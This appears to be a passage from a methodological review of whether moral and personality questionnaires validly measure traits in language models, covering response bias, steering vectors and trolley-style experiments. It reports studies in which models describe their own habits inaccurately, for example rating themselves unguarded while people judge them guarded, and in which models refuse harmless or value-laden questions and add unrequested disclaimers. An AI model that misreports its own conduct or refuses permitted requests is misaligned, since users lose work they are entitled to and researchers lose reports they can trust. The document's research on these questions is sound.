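Alpha and the CFI can disagree because only the CFI tests whether a scale measures one thing. If models differed only in how readily they agree, and every MFQ item correlated 0.5 with every other, the six care items would have an alpha of 0.86, and so would the six loyalty items. But the care and loyalty scores would also correlate 0.86 with each other, so the two scales would measure the same thing. Among the 1,282 Norwegians whose MFQ answers Andersen and Dichas used as a reference, care and fairness correlated 0.61 with each other but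 only 0.08 to 0.37 with the binding foundations. Models with acceptable alphas but no such gap would not show the human pattern.

The evidence against GPT-4 is weaker than the evidence against the other two models. With a single factor for each trait, GPT-4's data fitted almost exactly as well as the human data, and even the human data fell well short of the usual CFI standard of 0.95. The human figure for all five traits also comes from a different questionnaire. A hundred completed questionnaires is a small sample for 60 items, so some of the disorder in the factors may be noise. The clearest difference came when the researchers allowed for smaller facets within each trait and added a factor for the tendency to agree with items. The human data then fitted acceptably or nearly so, but the procedure could not find a solution for any of the three language models.

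### Newer models as survey respondents

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, ran a much larger test of personas. Their data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items about their attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. They described 100 of these employees to each of 37 models, using details such as age, education and job role, and asked the models to answer as those people would.

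Agreement bias was a much smaller problem than in 2023. On average, the models agreed 0.24 standard deviations more than people did, though individual models ranged from −0.54 to 1.26. In all 31 models that took repeated tests, answers to ordinary and reversed items were negatively correlated, as they should be, so it would be wrong to assume that a current model agrees with everything. The two studies measured the bias differently and used different questionnaires, so the figures don't show exactly how much the bias has changed.

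Other faults remained in the models' answers. Answers within a single questionnaire had a standard deviation of 1.19 points for people and 0.79 for the models, which used the middle of the scale more and the ends less. Alpha was higher in the models than in people for 79% of model-subscale combinations. By a common standard, a third of subscale pairs were too closely related to count as distinct in people's answers, compared with about two thirds in the models' answers.

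Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the higher alphas to the narrower range of answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because halving every answer's distance from the midpoint leaves all the correlations, and therefore standardized alpha, unchanged. They also suggest that a model reduces a profile to one general direction, such as "hardworking", and applies it to every subscale, which would explain both the high alphas and the blurred subscales. A model playing a "compassionate" persona could do the same on the MFQ-2, raising equality along with care because both sound kind.

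The researchers also combined several kinds of similarity to the human data into one score, where 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.81. A simple statistical simulation with no language model, fitted to the other 163 employees, scored 0.82, while the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89. The models got the direction of the main relationships right, for example that managers report more engagement, so they are useful for rough pilot work but can't replace a sample of people.

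### One dimension behind many questionnaires

A model without a persona can have a response style too. For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, treating each model as one respondent. The questionnaires covered subjects from anxiety to religion and included the MFQ. The main prompt did not say whether the model should answer as itself or as a person.

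The researchers reduced each questionnaire to the main dimension on which the models differed, then looked for a dimension common to all 45. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the resulting scores, and the second for 12.0%. The first had an absolute correlation above 0.50 with 32 of the 45 questionnaires.

To interpret the component, three psychology students rated 300 items without seeing any model's answers. Models that scored high on it more readily endorsed statements about inner experience, such as feeling overwhelmed, and less readily endorsed statements that make the respondent look good. Both relationships held when the researchers controlled for the other ratings, and the second was stronger. Asking the models to answer as a typical human also reduced their disagreements, especially on items that contributed to this pattern. The ratings explained only 22.1%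 of the differences between items, so they only partly explain the component.

The 47.1% may also exaggerate how much the questionnaires' official scores have in common, because choosing the dimension that separates the models most on each questionnaire favors a shared response style, if there is one. The study has no matching analysis of people, who may also show a broad common dimension across questionnaires about distress and well-being.

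Even so, this kind of style could easily affect a moral score. One care item in the MFQ-2 asks whether it pains the respondent to see somebody ignore another person's needs. A model trained not to claim feelings might answer 1, even if it answers 5 on the other five care items. Its care score would fall from 5 to 4.33 because of how it talks about itself, not how much weight it gives to suffering. That drop would be almost as large as the gap between Peru and Egypt in the human data.

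Plisiecki and colleagues' results for the MFQ are hard to interpret. Among the 34 models that answered every item, the analysis found two dimensions instead of five. These could correspond to the individualizing and binding foundations, the relevance and agreement formats, or a moral dimension and a response style. There may also have been too few models to detect five dimensions across 32 items, which included the two attention checks.

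The set also included the Gavagai scale, eight items about a meaningless word. It too produced two dimensions. The first accounted for 27.9% of the variation in answers, compared with 23.5% for the MFQ's first. Short scales tend to give higher percentages, so the nonsense items were not necessarily more coherent than the moral ones. But finding dimensions in a model's answers isn't enough to show that the questionnaire measured anything.

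Some of what looks like a moral trait in a model is therefore probably response style. Nobody can yet say what share of an MFQ score is response style, and the share is likely to differ between items about what is right and items about what the respondent feels.

### Whether AI needs its own tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop AI-specific ones. They give two main reasons. Models don't belong to the population used to calibrate the test, so the links between items and traits may differ. The trait itself may also not apply to models, because psychologists derived it from the behavior of people with bodies and social lives.

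Sühr and colleagues add that a human-looking score is weak evidence of a human trait. In one sample, people's average Big Five scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A program that always answers 5 scores 5 on ordinary items and 1 on reversed ones, so with equal numbers of each it averages 3, which is within that range. They want tests that a false theory would probably fail. They also cite a study by Jung and colleagues in which measures of sexism, racism and morality designed for people did not transfer to models.

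A test written for AI models may not solve the problem, however. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the analysis weighted the answers so that each model counted once. Five factors emerged, with alphas of at least 0.930, and they stayed much the same when Contreras split the data in half.

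Contreras then collected 2,500 answers from the models to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five traits. The models' self-descriptions correlated only 0.09 on average with these ratings. The ratings were noisy, but reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. For caution, which people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's self-description was slightly less guarded than the average model's, but people rated it as much more guarded than average.

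These results are stronger evidence against using self-description to measure models than against studying human traits in them. A new questionnaire about "AI care" could have excellent alphas and still reveal little about how a model treats a distressed user. *Position* calls for tests that start from the ways models differ in behavior and that predict behavior in new situations, so new questions alone would not be enough.

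The best argument for keeping human instruments is that some questions about models are questions about human concepts. A developer who wants an assistant to care about suffering means care in the ordinary sense, and a test built around whatever separates one model from another might not measure that. The MFQ-2 also provides fixed wording, a stated theory and human data, which an improvised test would lack. Sühr and colleagues (2023) accept that human tests could be informative where models behave enough like people, provided researchers establish this case by case.

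On the present evidence, it is reasonable to keep the MFQ-2 as a standard set of statements for comparing a model's answers before and after a change. This comparison doesn't assume that the model has a human trait or that its care score means what it would in a person. Ranking models by how "caring" they are requires evidence for those assumptions, and so far there is little.

### The questionnaire and the vignettes in the same model

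A model with a general concern for care should show it in more than one format. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, tested this by giving the MFQ and the Moral Foundations Vignettes to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They also tried Gemini Pro and Llama 2, but neither produced valid results.

According to Araujo (2025), a co-author, both models were reasonably consistent within each instrument compared with people. But the values they endorsed in the abstract on the MFQ conflicted with their judgments of concrete violations in the vignettes, a conflict the researchers call hypocrisy.

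"Hypocrisy" suggests that the model holds a value and betrays it, which is more than a researcher can infer from two sets of ratings. The two instruments measure different judgments on different scales, so to compare them fairly, a researcher has to express each score relative to people's answers on the same instrument. Suppose that a model scores 4.6 on a care questionnaire where people average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 3.0 on care vignettes where people average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The model is 1.2 standard deviations above the human average on the questionnaire and 1.0 below it on the vignettes. That is a real inconsistency, but it could come from reluctance to call strangers "extremely wrong" as easily as from insincere compassion.

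Both models are old, and two models are too few to show how the instruments relate in general. Contreras's study suggests that the problem is wider. Models rated statements about themselves on some items and chose among four responses to a scenario on others. Across the 25 models, scores from the two formats had an average correlation of −0.067, even when both covered the same trait. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a similar split, in which models that did well at judging one moral statement often struggled to compare two.

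The disagreement between a model's two care scores makes it more informative to test steering across formats, as Yu and colleagues did. The scores can start far apart and still rise together under steering. A developer should report both changes, because a vector that makes the model praise compassion without judging cruelty more harshly has a narrower effect than its name suggests.

### Checks to make before trusting a score

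A researcher can test for most of these problems by changing one part of the questionnaire at a time.

| Check | What to change | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed items | Add statements such as "Other people's pain is none of my business" | The model tends to agree with any statement |
| Reversed scales | List the options in the opposite order, then separately make 1 mean full agreement | The model favors a position or a number |
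| Paraphrases | Reword each item without changing its meaning | The score depends on particular words |
| Open answers | Ask for advice or a verdict in the model's own words, and have people rate it | The score may reflect how the model uses rating scales or describes itself |
| Nonsense items | Keep the format but replace the moral content with invented words | The format alone can produce high scores or apparent factors |

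Reversed items also help researchers estimate how much of a change comes from a general tendency to agree. Suppose a steering vector raises agreement with ordinary care items by 0.6 points and with reversed ones by 0.4. If both kinds of item are equally sensitive, the change in concern for care is half the difference, (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.1, and the change in the tendency to agree is half the sum, 0.5. Without reversed items, a researcher would have attributed the whole 0.6 to concern for care.

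Reversed items are better written without "not", because some models have had trouble with negation. Reversed items can't detect a model that stays close to the middle of the scale, because a model that answers 3 to everything shows no bias toward agreeing. The researcher should therefore also look at how widely the answers spread.

*You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) distinguishes a model's sensitivity to irrelevant changes in a prompt from its consistency across paraphrases. How much either matters depends on the size of the difference the researcher wants to interpret. If paraphrasing moves a care score by 0.4 points, a gap of 0.3 between two models means little. But a rise of 0.3 after steering could still be meaningful if it appears under every paraphrase.

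Humans should rate at least some of the open answers. For the trait Contreras called responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with ratings from other language models but only 0.18 with ratings from humans. A researcher who used only models as raters could have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

The nonsense items are most useful as a control for steering. Before steering, a model might reasonably give them all the middle rating. If a care vector then raises agreement with "Gavagai is one of the most important virtues" as much as with the same sentence about compassion, the vector has made the model more likely to agree with statements in general, or with statements about virtue. If agreement rises only for the sentence about compassion, those explanations become much less likely.

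Researchers should count refusals separately in every version. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) warns that models trained for safety tend to refuse the most value-laden questions, so the missing answers are not a random sample. Sühr and colleagues (2023) scored a missing answer as 3. On a moral questionnaire, that would turn a refusal to discuss sexual purity into a moderate opinion about it. If steering then made the model stop refusing and answer 1, its purity score would fall, even though the model never gave the earlier 3.

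## Testing whether answers to vignettes predict conduct

Even when a care score is consistent across reworded and reversed items, it only summarizes a model's answers to a test. A developer who wants a kinder assistant needs those answers to predict how the assistant treats its users. Psychologists have argued for years about whether people's answers predict their conduct, mostly over the trolley problem. In its usual form, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

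### What artificial dilemmas leave out

Diverting the trolley is usually called utilitarian or consequentialist because it minimizes harm, while refusing is called deontological because it respects a rule against harming an innocent person. In *Revisiting External Validity* (2014), Bauman and colleagues object that people often find such cases funny, and that the cases look nothing like the moral situations people face and may not engage the same mental processes as those situations do.

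A test can be artificial and still be valid. An eye chart looks like nothing people read in daily life, but it helps predict whether they can read a road sign. So the vignettes' lack of realism is a reason to check whether the answers predict conduct, but it doesn't prove that they fail to.

Kahane and colleagues (2015) raised a problem that would remain even if everyone took the dilemmas seriously. Utilitarianism asks for impartial concern for everybody's welfare, so people who give "utilitarian" answers should show more of it. In two of their four studies, the people most willing to sacrifice one person to save others were also more lenient about misconduct in business, scored higher on psychopathic traits, gave less money to charity and identified less with humanity. In the other two, willingness to sacrifice was unrelated to typical utilitarian views, such as the view that people ought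 to help distant strangers in need.

Somebody can agree to sacrifice one person to save five because they care about the five or because they are indifferent to the one, and the answer is the same either way. A steering vector built from "utilitarian" answers might therefore make a model more impartial or merely more callous.

The best argument for artificial cases is that they isolate variables. In a hospital short of ventilators, the patients differ in age, prognosis and family circumstances, and the doctor also has to consider the law. In a trolley case, a researcher can change only whether the agent pulls a lever or pushes a man, and attribute any change in the verdicts to that difference. Bialek (2019) defends hypothetical dilemmas against what he calls "antitrolley" arguments, and Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, argue that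 moral judgments are worth studying whether or not they match behavior. These are good reasons to run experiments on judgment, but they don't help anyone who wants to use the answers to predict conduct.

### A choice about mice

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, directly tested whether answers to vignettes predict conduct. Students rated how appropriate the sacrifice was in ten hypothetical dilemmas, from 1 to 5. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and found two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse, connected to an electroshock machine. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds a very painful but nonlethal shock would hit the five mice, unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read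 a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

| | Described mice | Mice in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Students who redirected the shock | 66% | 84% |
| Odds ratio for each extra point on the ten dilemmas | 2.14 | 1.35 |
| p-value for that odds ratio | 0.030 | 0.406 |

The first row shows that the description was a poor guide to how often people would act. A measure can still identify who is more likely to act even if it gets the average wrong, and the odds ratios test this. For a student with a 66% probability of redirecting the described shock, scoring one point higher on the dilemmas raises the probability to about 81%. In the laboratory, the same extra point raises it only from 84% to about 88%, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

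Bostyn and colleagues go further than their data allow when they conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting actual behavior. The 95% confidence interval for the laboratory odds ratio, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes 2.14, the odds ratio for the imagined choice, so the study doesn't show that the dilemmas predicted the laboratory choice any worse than the imagined one. A separate Bayesian analysis favored "no link" by 5.6 to 1, but it assumed in advance that very large effects were plausible, which makes a small effect look more like none.

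Some students also doubted that the shocks were real. On average, the students were 55% sure that no shock would come, although only 12 were certain, and most felt very uncomfortable. Excluding the skeptics did not change the results.

The dilemmas do seem to have measured something real, since students who had favored sacrifice on paper felt less doubt and discomfort about what they did in the laboratory. Psychopathic traits correlated 0.24 with the answers on paper but did not predict the choice about the mice. This fits Kahane and colleagues' suspicion that callousness affects hypothetical verdicts, though a choice that 84% of people make the same way is hard to predict from any trait.

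### Shocking people, twice

A larger experiment later replaced the mice with people and, unlike the mouse experiment, used real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants decided whether to let two of the researchers' confederates receive a painful electric shock or to give it to a third instead. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". A weak link is also compatible with the results of the mouse experiment and is the best current estimate for people.

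Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more equally. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second, and the switching rate is consistent with this. If 79% of people chose to shock the single person each time, and the two choices were independent, 33% would switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21).

Many of the people who switched between the first choice and the second were following a sensible principle, that nobody should suffer twice while others escape. A psychologist who treated the two choices as repeated measurements of "utilitarianism" would find them unreliable. Conduct therefore needs interpreting as much as answers do, and a single act is weak evidence of anyone's general disposition.

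Real stakes also don't always push people in the same direction. Colman and colleagues describe getting the opposite result to the mouse study in their own research, where the stakes were meals for orphans in Uganda. Researchers therefore can't correct hypothetical answers by adding a fixed amount.

### How a habit of answering "no" can pass for a principle

A small change in a question can reverse a language model's advice. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung et al., 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that pitted self-interest against the common good. When weighing good and bad consequences conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people did.

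A second study found that most of the models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no". Their advice could therefore flip when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant the opposite. Both effects reappeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots.

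Suppose a tester repeatedly asks a model about a friend who is cheating on his taxes. The model recommends reporting the friend in 20% of its answers to "Should I report him?" and in 60% of its answers to "Should I keep quiet?", where "no" counts as recommending a report. A tester who used only the first question would conclude that the model strongly favors loyalty to friends, because 20% is 30 points below an even split. The average across both questions is 40%, which is 10 points below an even split. The other 20 points came from the model's tendency to answer "no".

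Averaging answers across the two versions doesn't remove omission bias, because keeping quiet means doing nothing in both. To separate that bias from loyalty, the tester needs a case in which loyalty requires action, such as defending a friend whom colleagues unfairly criticize. If the model advises silence there too, a preference for inaction explains its answers better than loyalty does.

The lean towards "no" is also the opposite of the lean towards agreement that researchers have found in some models on rating scales. A correction that works for one format could therefore make results from another less accurate.

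### Three questionnaires and three tasks

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far of whether moral questionnaires predict what models do. The researchers gave 17 models the original MFQ and two questionnaires about prejudice, then paired each questionnaire with a task an ordinary user might set.

| Questionnaire | Task | What the conduct score measures |
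|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations | How far the choice of words follows gender stereotypes |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighborhoods in ten American cities to Black and white users | How much better off the neighborhoods recommended to white users are |
| MFQ | Give advice on 227 moral dilemmas | How often the advice favors each foundation |

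They first tested reliability by changing details of the questionnaires and counting how many answers stayed the same. The shares of unchanged answers below are their published figures averaged over the 17 models.

| Change | Sexism | Racism | MFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question mark instead of a colon at the end of the prompt | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| Reworded items | 57% | 62% | 63% |
| Answer options in reverse order | 65% | 62% | 58% |

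Jung and colleagues consider the models' stability acceptable when the items are reworded but poor when the options are reversed. The averages are about the same, but the standards of comparison differ. Rewording can slightly change an item's meaning, so they compared the models with 144 people who answered both versions and sometimes changed their answers too. Reversing the options makes little difference to people, so a share of 58% is a much worse result in that test.

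Individual models varied a lot. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism scale when the options were reversed. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, kept none of them, although it kept all of them when the punctuation changed. A model that always picked the first option would produce this pattern.

The questionnaires did relate to one another as they do in people. Models that scored higher on racism tended to score higher on sexism, and models that put more weight on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Models with higher fairness scores tended to score slightly lower on hostile sexism. A general tendency to agree with statements can't explain that last result, because it would tend to raise both scores. But all these scores come from models describing themselves on rating scales, so the correlations between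 them are fairly weak evidence of validity.

The comparison with conduct is the more demanding test, and the questionnaires failed it. Jung and colleagues excluded one model that did not follow the task instructions. Across the other 16, the correlations between questionnaire scores and conduct were negative or weakly positive for every construct. For sexism and racism they were moderately to strongly negative, so models with better questionnaire scores tended to behave worse.

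### Moral advice, foundation by foundation

For the MFQ, the researchers took dilemmas about care, fairness and loyalty from an existing collection and built those about authority and purity from Reddit posts. GPT-4o labeled whether each piece of advice favored the relevant foundation. Its labels matched human labels in 88% of a sample of 100.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Average share of advice favoring it | Range across 16 models |
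|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 43 | 65% | 59–71% |
| Care | 37 | 56% | 44–64% |
| Purity | 44 | 51% | 39–57% |
| Loyalty | 43 | 37% | 32–46% |
| Authority | 60 | 28% | 23–34% |

For all five, the MFQ score had at most a weak positive correlation with the advice. A model that endorsed care more strongly on the questionnaire was not reliably more likely to recommend the caring option.

The dilemmas differ, so the averages can't show that models value fairness far more than authority, though they may appear to. People who ask Reddit about a conflict with their boss probably have a better case for disobeying than most employees do.

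The most and least deferential models are 11 percentage points apart, which is fewer than seven of the 60 authority dilemmas. On purity, 14 of the 16 models scored between 49% and 57%, a spread of three or four dilemmas. When models give such similar advice, there is little variation for a questionnaire to predict, and random error makes up a larger share of it. This alone could keep the correlations low.

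### Whether the questionnaire or the task is at fault

Jung and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch, both of them problems with the questionnaires. A blunt statement about women or Black people may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. Rating scales may also produce different answers from the open-ended requests people usually make.

Both suggestions are plausible. But Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when a prediction fails, the test may be invalid, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have failed to test the prediction properly. The tasks in this study therefore deserve as much scrutiny as the questionnaires.

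In one dilemma, a family dog that has always been gentle bites and seriously injures a child. Advice to keep the dog is labeled as against care, because the dog might bite again. But one of the MFQ's care items is the statement that hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst things a person can do. A model that follows this principle would score higher on the questionnaire but might score lower on the dilemma.

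The loyalty example is just as debatable. Reporting an underperforming colleague to the manager counts as loyal, presumably to the team, though the colleague would not call it loyal. The purity example gives the model credit for advising someone to confront a friend about her body odor, which has little to do with the questionnaire's items about chastity and God.

Omission bias could also distort these scores. A model that leans towards doing nothing would lose the point for reporting the colleague, but would gain one in an authority dilemma where deferring to the boss's evident wishes means keeping quiet about an event. Advice that favours both options equally counts for neither, so a model that hedges will score low on all five foundations.

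A different problem with the housing task is that a model can't steer white users towards rich neighborhoods, however prejudiced it is, if it can't tell which neighborhoods are rich. Gemma 3 1B showed almost no gap between Black and white users (0.01 on the study's index). In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap grew with model size, from 0.86 to 3.21. Larger models may also be better at recognizing the acceptable answer on a racism questionnaire. General ability could then produce the negative correlation between good answers and good conduct, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. The researchers could check this by asking each model to rank the same neighborhoods by income and comparing models with similar local knowledge.

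Even if this were so, the larger models would still give different recommendations to users of different races, and a low score on the racism scale would still be falsely reassuring.

The scoring of the reference letters has a smaller flaw. The published list of "communal" words, which stereotypes associate with women, includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so the pronoun in "her skill" counts as communal but the one in "his skill" doesn't. Suppose two 300-word letters are identical except for the name and pronouns, and each has 12 other communal words, three uses of "him" or "her" as an object and nine of "his" or "her" as a possessive. A pair with no stereotyping should score 1, but this pair scores about 1.13 when averaged over the five categories of words. The flaw makes the letters look more sexist than they are, but it has less effect on the ranking of the models because it affects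 them all in much the same way.

The sample is also very small, with sixteen models from only four developers. Even if the observed correlation were zero, the true correlation could be as strong as about 0.5 in either direction.

The study used only one task per construct, which makes the result harder to interpret. MFQ scores that don't match a model's advice about dilemmas might still match other conduct, such as how it treats a rude user. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their results are good evidence against using these questionnaires as a substitute for testing a model on the job it will do, but weaker evidence that the MFQ predicts no moral conduct at all.

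### When the questionnaire is about models' own habits

Models' self-ratings on the Contreras questionnaire, described in the previous section, also barely matched people's ratings of the models' behavior. That questionnaire covers models' own habits, so the MFQ's focus on human concerns may not fully explain its failure.

Noise in the behavioral ratings doesn't explain this away. If two scores have reliabilities a and b, random error shrinks the correlation between them:

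observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

For guardedness (caution and a readiness to refuse), reliability was about 0.94 for the self-ratings and 0.62 for the human ratings. A true correlation of 0.5 would therefore appear as about 0.38. The observed correlation was −0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.16, so even a moderately strong positive link is unlikely. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

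Contreras also compared the self-ratings with features of the text that a computer can count. Models' ratings of their own wordiness correlated only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote. Judging wordiness requires no theory of morality, and training gives models little obvious reason to misreport it. If their self-ratings are this inaccurate about wordiness, they are unlikely to be more accurate about something as hard to observe as compassion.

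The study also has limits, since none of its five traits is moral and it measured behavior only through replies to 20 kinds of request, four for each trait. But it reached a similar result to Jung and colleagues using different constructs, questions and tasks, which makes it less likely that faults in one set of materials explain both results.

Both studies compare different models, whereas steering changes one model. A steering vector could raise a model's care score and also make it kinder, even if care scores and kindness are unrelated across models. If they were correlated across models, raising one model's score still might not make it kinder. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's conduct before and after steering.

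### Choosing conduct to measure

Researchers can validate a care questionnaire by testing whether its scores predict caring behavior, but the test is circular if the choice of behavior assumes what is being tested. Trying several tasks and keeping the one that matches the scores assumes that the questionnaire works, while letting the theory's supporters decide which action is "caring" assumes that the theory is right.

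To avoid the first mistake, the researcher should choose the tasks and say what result would count as failure before collecting any data. To avoid the second, the researcher should have people who know neither the theory nor the models' scores decide which replies show care. If they disagree about the dilemma of the dog that bit the child, it can't serve as a test of care, though it may still be useful for studying how models handle disagreement.

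Suppose a user asks for help with an email to her landlord about a broken boiler, and mentions that her baby has just come home from hospital. A caring assistant would notice that the baby needs warmth now and suggest a way to get it. In a matched request, the user lives alone and is away until spring. People rate how well each reply attends to the user's situation. A model that fills every email with sympathy would get high ratings for concern on both versions, so the difference between the two ratings is a better measure of care than the first rating alone.

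The task should also make both good and bad conduct possible. If every model suggests a heater, the results don't distinguish between the models, and if some models fail only because they write poor English, the task measures ability. The researcher can rule out the second problem by asking directly what a newborn needs in a cold flat. If a model answers correctly but ignored the baby in the email, its failure wasn't due to a lack of knowledge.

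Simple counts also need checking against human ratings. Contreras counted phrases that usually signal a refusal, expecting them to identify guarded replies. But the count correlated −0.42 with human ratings of guardedness, meaning that replies with more of these phrases tended to be rated less guarded, so Contreras did not use the measure. A count of sympathetic phrases could fail in the same way if people found the phrases hollow.

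A test of whether vignette answers predict conduct needs about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and more if many of the models are closely related. With 20 models, it makes more sense to report a range of plausible values for the correlation than to conclude that the questionnaire does or doesn't predict conduct.

The test needs at least two different tasks, such as noticing a need that the user mentions in passing and declining to help somebody humiliate a classmate. If a model's conduct on one task predicts its conduct on the other, but the care score predicts neither, the problem is probably the questionnaire. If the two tasks don't predict each other either, "care" may not be one trait in models, and no single score could predict both.

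## Measuring everything a steering vector changes

Yu and colleagues steered models on a large scale with vectors for all five moral foundations. They tested each model with and without a vector on questions the vector should affect. They did less testing on questions it should not affect, so it is hard to tell how much of the change they found is specific to the foundation each vector is named after.

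### How the experiment worked

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes to between 216 and 242 texts per foundation, plus 216 about breaches of social norms. Experts reviewed the new texts, and in a separate check 39 people rated the original and new violations as about equally wrong (3.45 and 3.31 out of 5). The researchers computed a difference-in-means vector for each foundation at every layer, with the social norm texts as set B, and scaled it to a length of one. They did this for the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, 14 in total.

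The texts share a format, but those for all five foundations are on average a little longer than the social norm texts. The care texts, for example, average 14.1 words and the social norm texts 11.9. Every vector may therefore partly encode text length.

Before steering, the researchers tested whether the vectors could pick out moral content in Reddit posts that people had labeled. They measured the separation between moral and non-moral posts in units of the spread within each group. In the base models, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, depending on the model and foundation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest separation, a random post about a foundation scored higher than a random non-moral post about 66% of the time (chance is 50%).

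So the vectors carry some information that isn't specific to the vignettes, but not much. These figures also come from the layer with the largest separation among those where moral posts scored higher, as they should. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored lower in a third of the layers.

For the steering itself, Yu and colleagues set the strength as a fraction, ρ, of the typical length of an activation at that layer, r:

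h' = h + ρrv

They scored the model on the MFQ-2 at each of seven values of ρ from −0.20 to 0.20, then fitted a straight line to the seven scores. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the line sloped upward and fitted well for at least one layer. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B.

A perfect linear fit does not imply a large effect, and some of these 68 effects are very small. The change at the strongest setting is the slope multiplied by 0.20. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B has an overall slope of 1.42, so it rises 0.28 points on the five-point scale. The base version of Mistral-7B has a slope of 0.13, so it rises only 0.026 points.

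### Choosing the layer with the test's own questions

For each foundation, Yu and colleagues selected the layer where the vector raised that foundation's MFQ-2 score most steeply. They then reported the slope at that layer, measured on the same questions. Because an upward slope was a condition for passing, the upward slopes they reported aren't evidence that the vectors work.

Suppose a random vector, unrelated to care, has an even chance of raising the care score at any one layer. Neighboring layers behave alike, so a model's 32 layers might amount to only five independent chances. The probability that the score rises on at least one of the five is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, which matches the experiment's success rate of 68 out of 70.

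The straightness of the lines is weaker evidence than it seems. Yu and colleagues calculated the scores directly from the model's probabilities, so they contain no sampling error, and small shifts in almost any direction tend to have roughly proportional effects. A random vector might therefore produce straight lines too. It would probably fail at some layers, but how often is unknown because the researchers report no steering with random vectors. The share of layers that passed would have been more informative than whether at least one did.

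Selection can also exaggerate the size of an effect. Suppose the true slope is 0.10 at all 32 layers, and quirks in the wording of the six care items shift the measured slope independently at each layer, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 32 measured slopes is on average about two standard deviations above the true one, so the selected slope would be about 0.20, twice the true value. With six new care items, the slope at that layer would fall back to about 0.10. The exaggeration would be smaller if neighboring layers shared the same quirks.

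A researcher can easily fix this problem by choosing the layer using three care items and reporting the effect on the other three, or by choosing it using the vignettes and reporting the effect on the MFQ-2. Random vectors should go through the same search, so that each one is also tested at its best layer. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar weakness in their comparison of steering methods, since they chose each method's strength on the full set of test questions.

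### Schwartz values, politics and general knowledge

Yu and colleagues also tested the model on a 21-item questionnaire about Schwartz's basic values and on a single item where it places itself between "very liberal" and "very conservative". They used neither test to choose the layer. For both tests they built a different vector, from care texts minus authority texts. They explain that the original care vector captures whether care is present, not whether a model prefers individualizing values to binding ones.

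Steering a model towards care should raise its scores on universalism and benevolence, lower its scores on tradition and conformity, and make it describe itself as more liberal. Across 14 models and six value scores, 64 of the 84 changes (76%) went in the predicted direction.

The 84 results are far from independent. One of the six scores, self-transcendence, is the average of universalism and benevolence, and another overlaps with the rest. It is safer to count models. In ten of the 14, at least five of the six scores moved as predicted. If each model as a whole were equally likely to move in either direction, ten or more would move in the predicted direction about 9% of the time. This is suggestive, and it is better evidence than the 68 out of 70, because here the vector could have failed. But the count ignores the size of each change. Benevolence in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B counts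 as a success with a slope of 0.001, which amounts to 0.0002 points at full strength.

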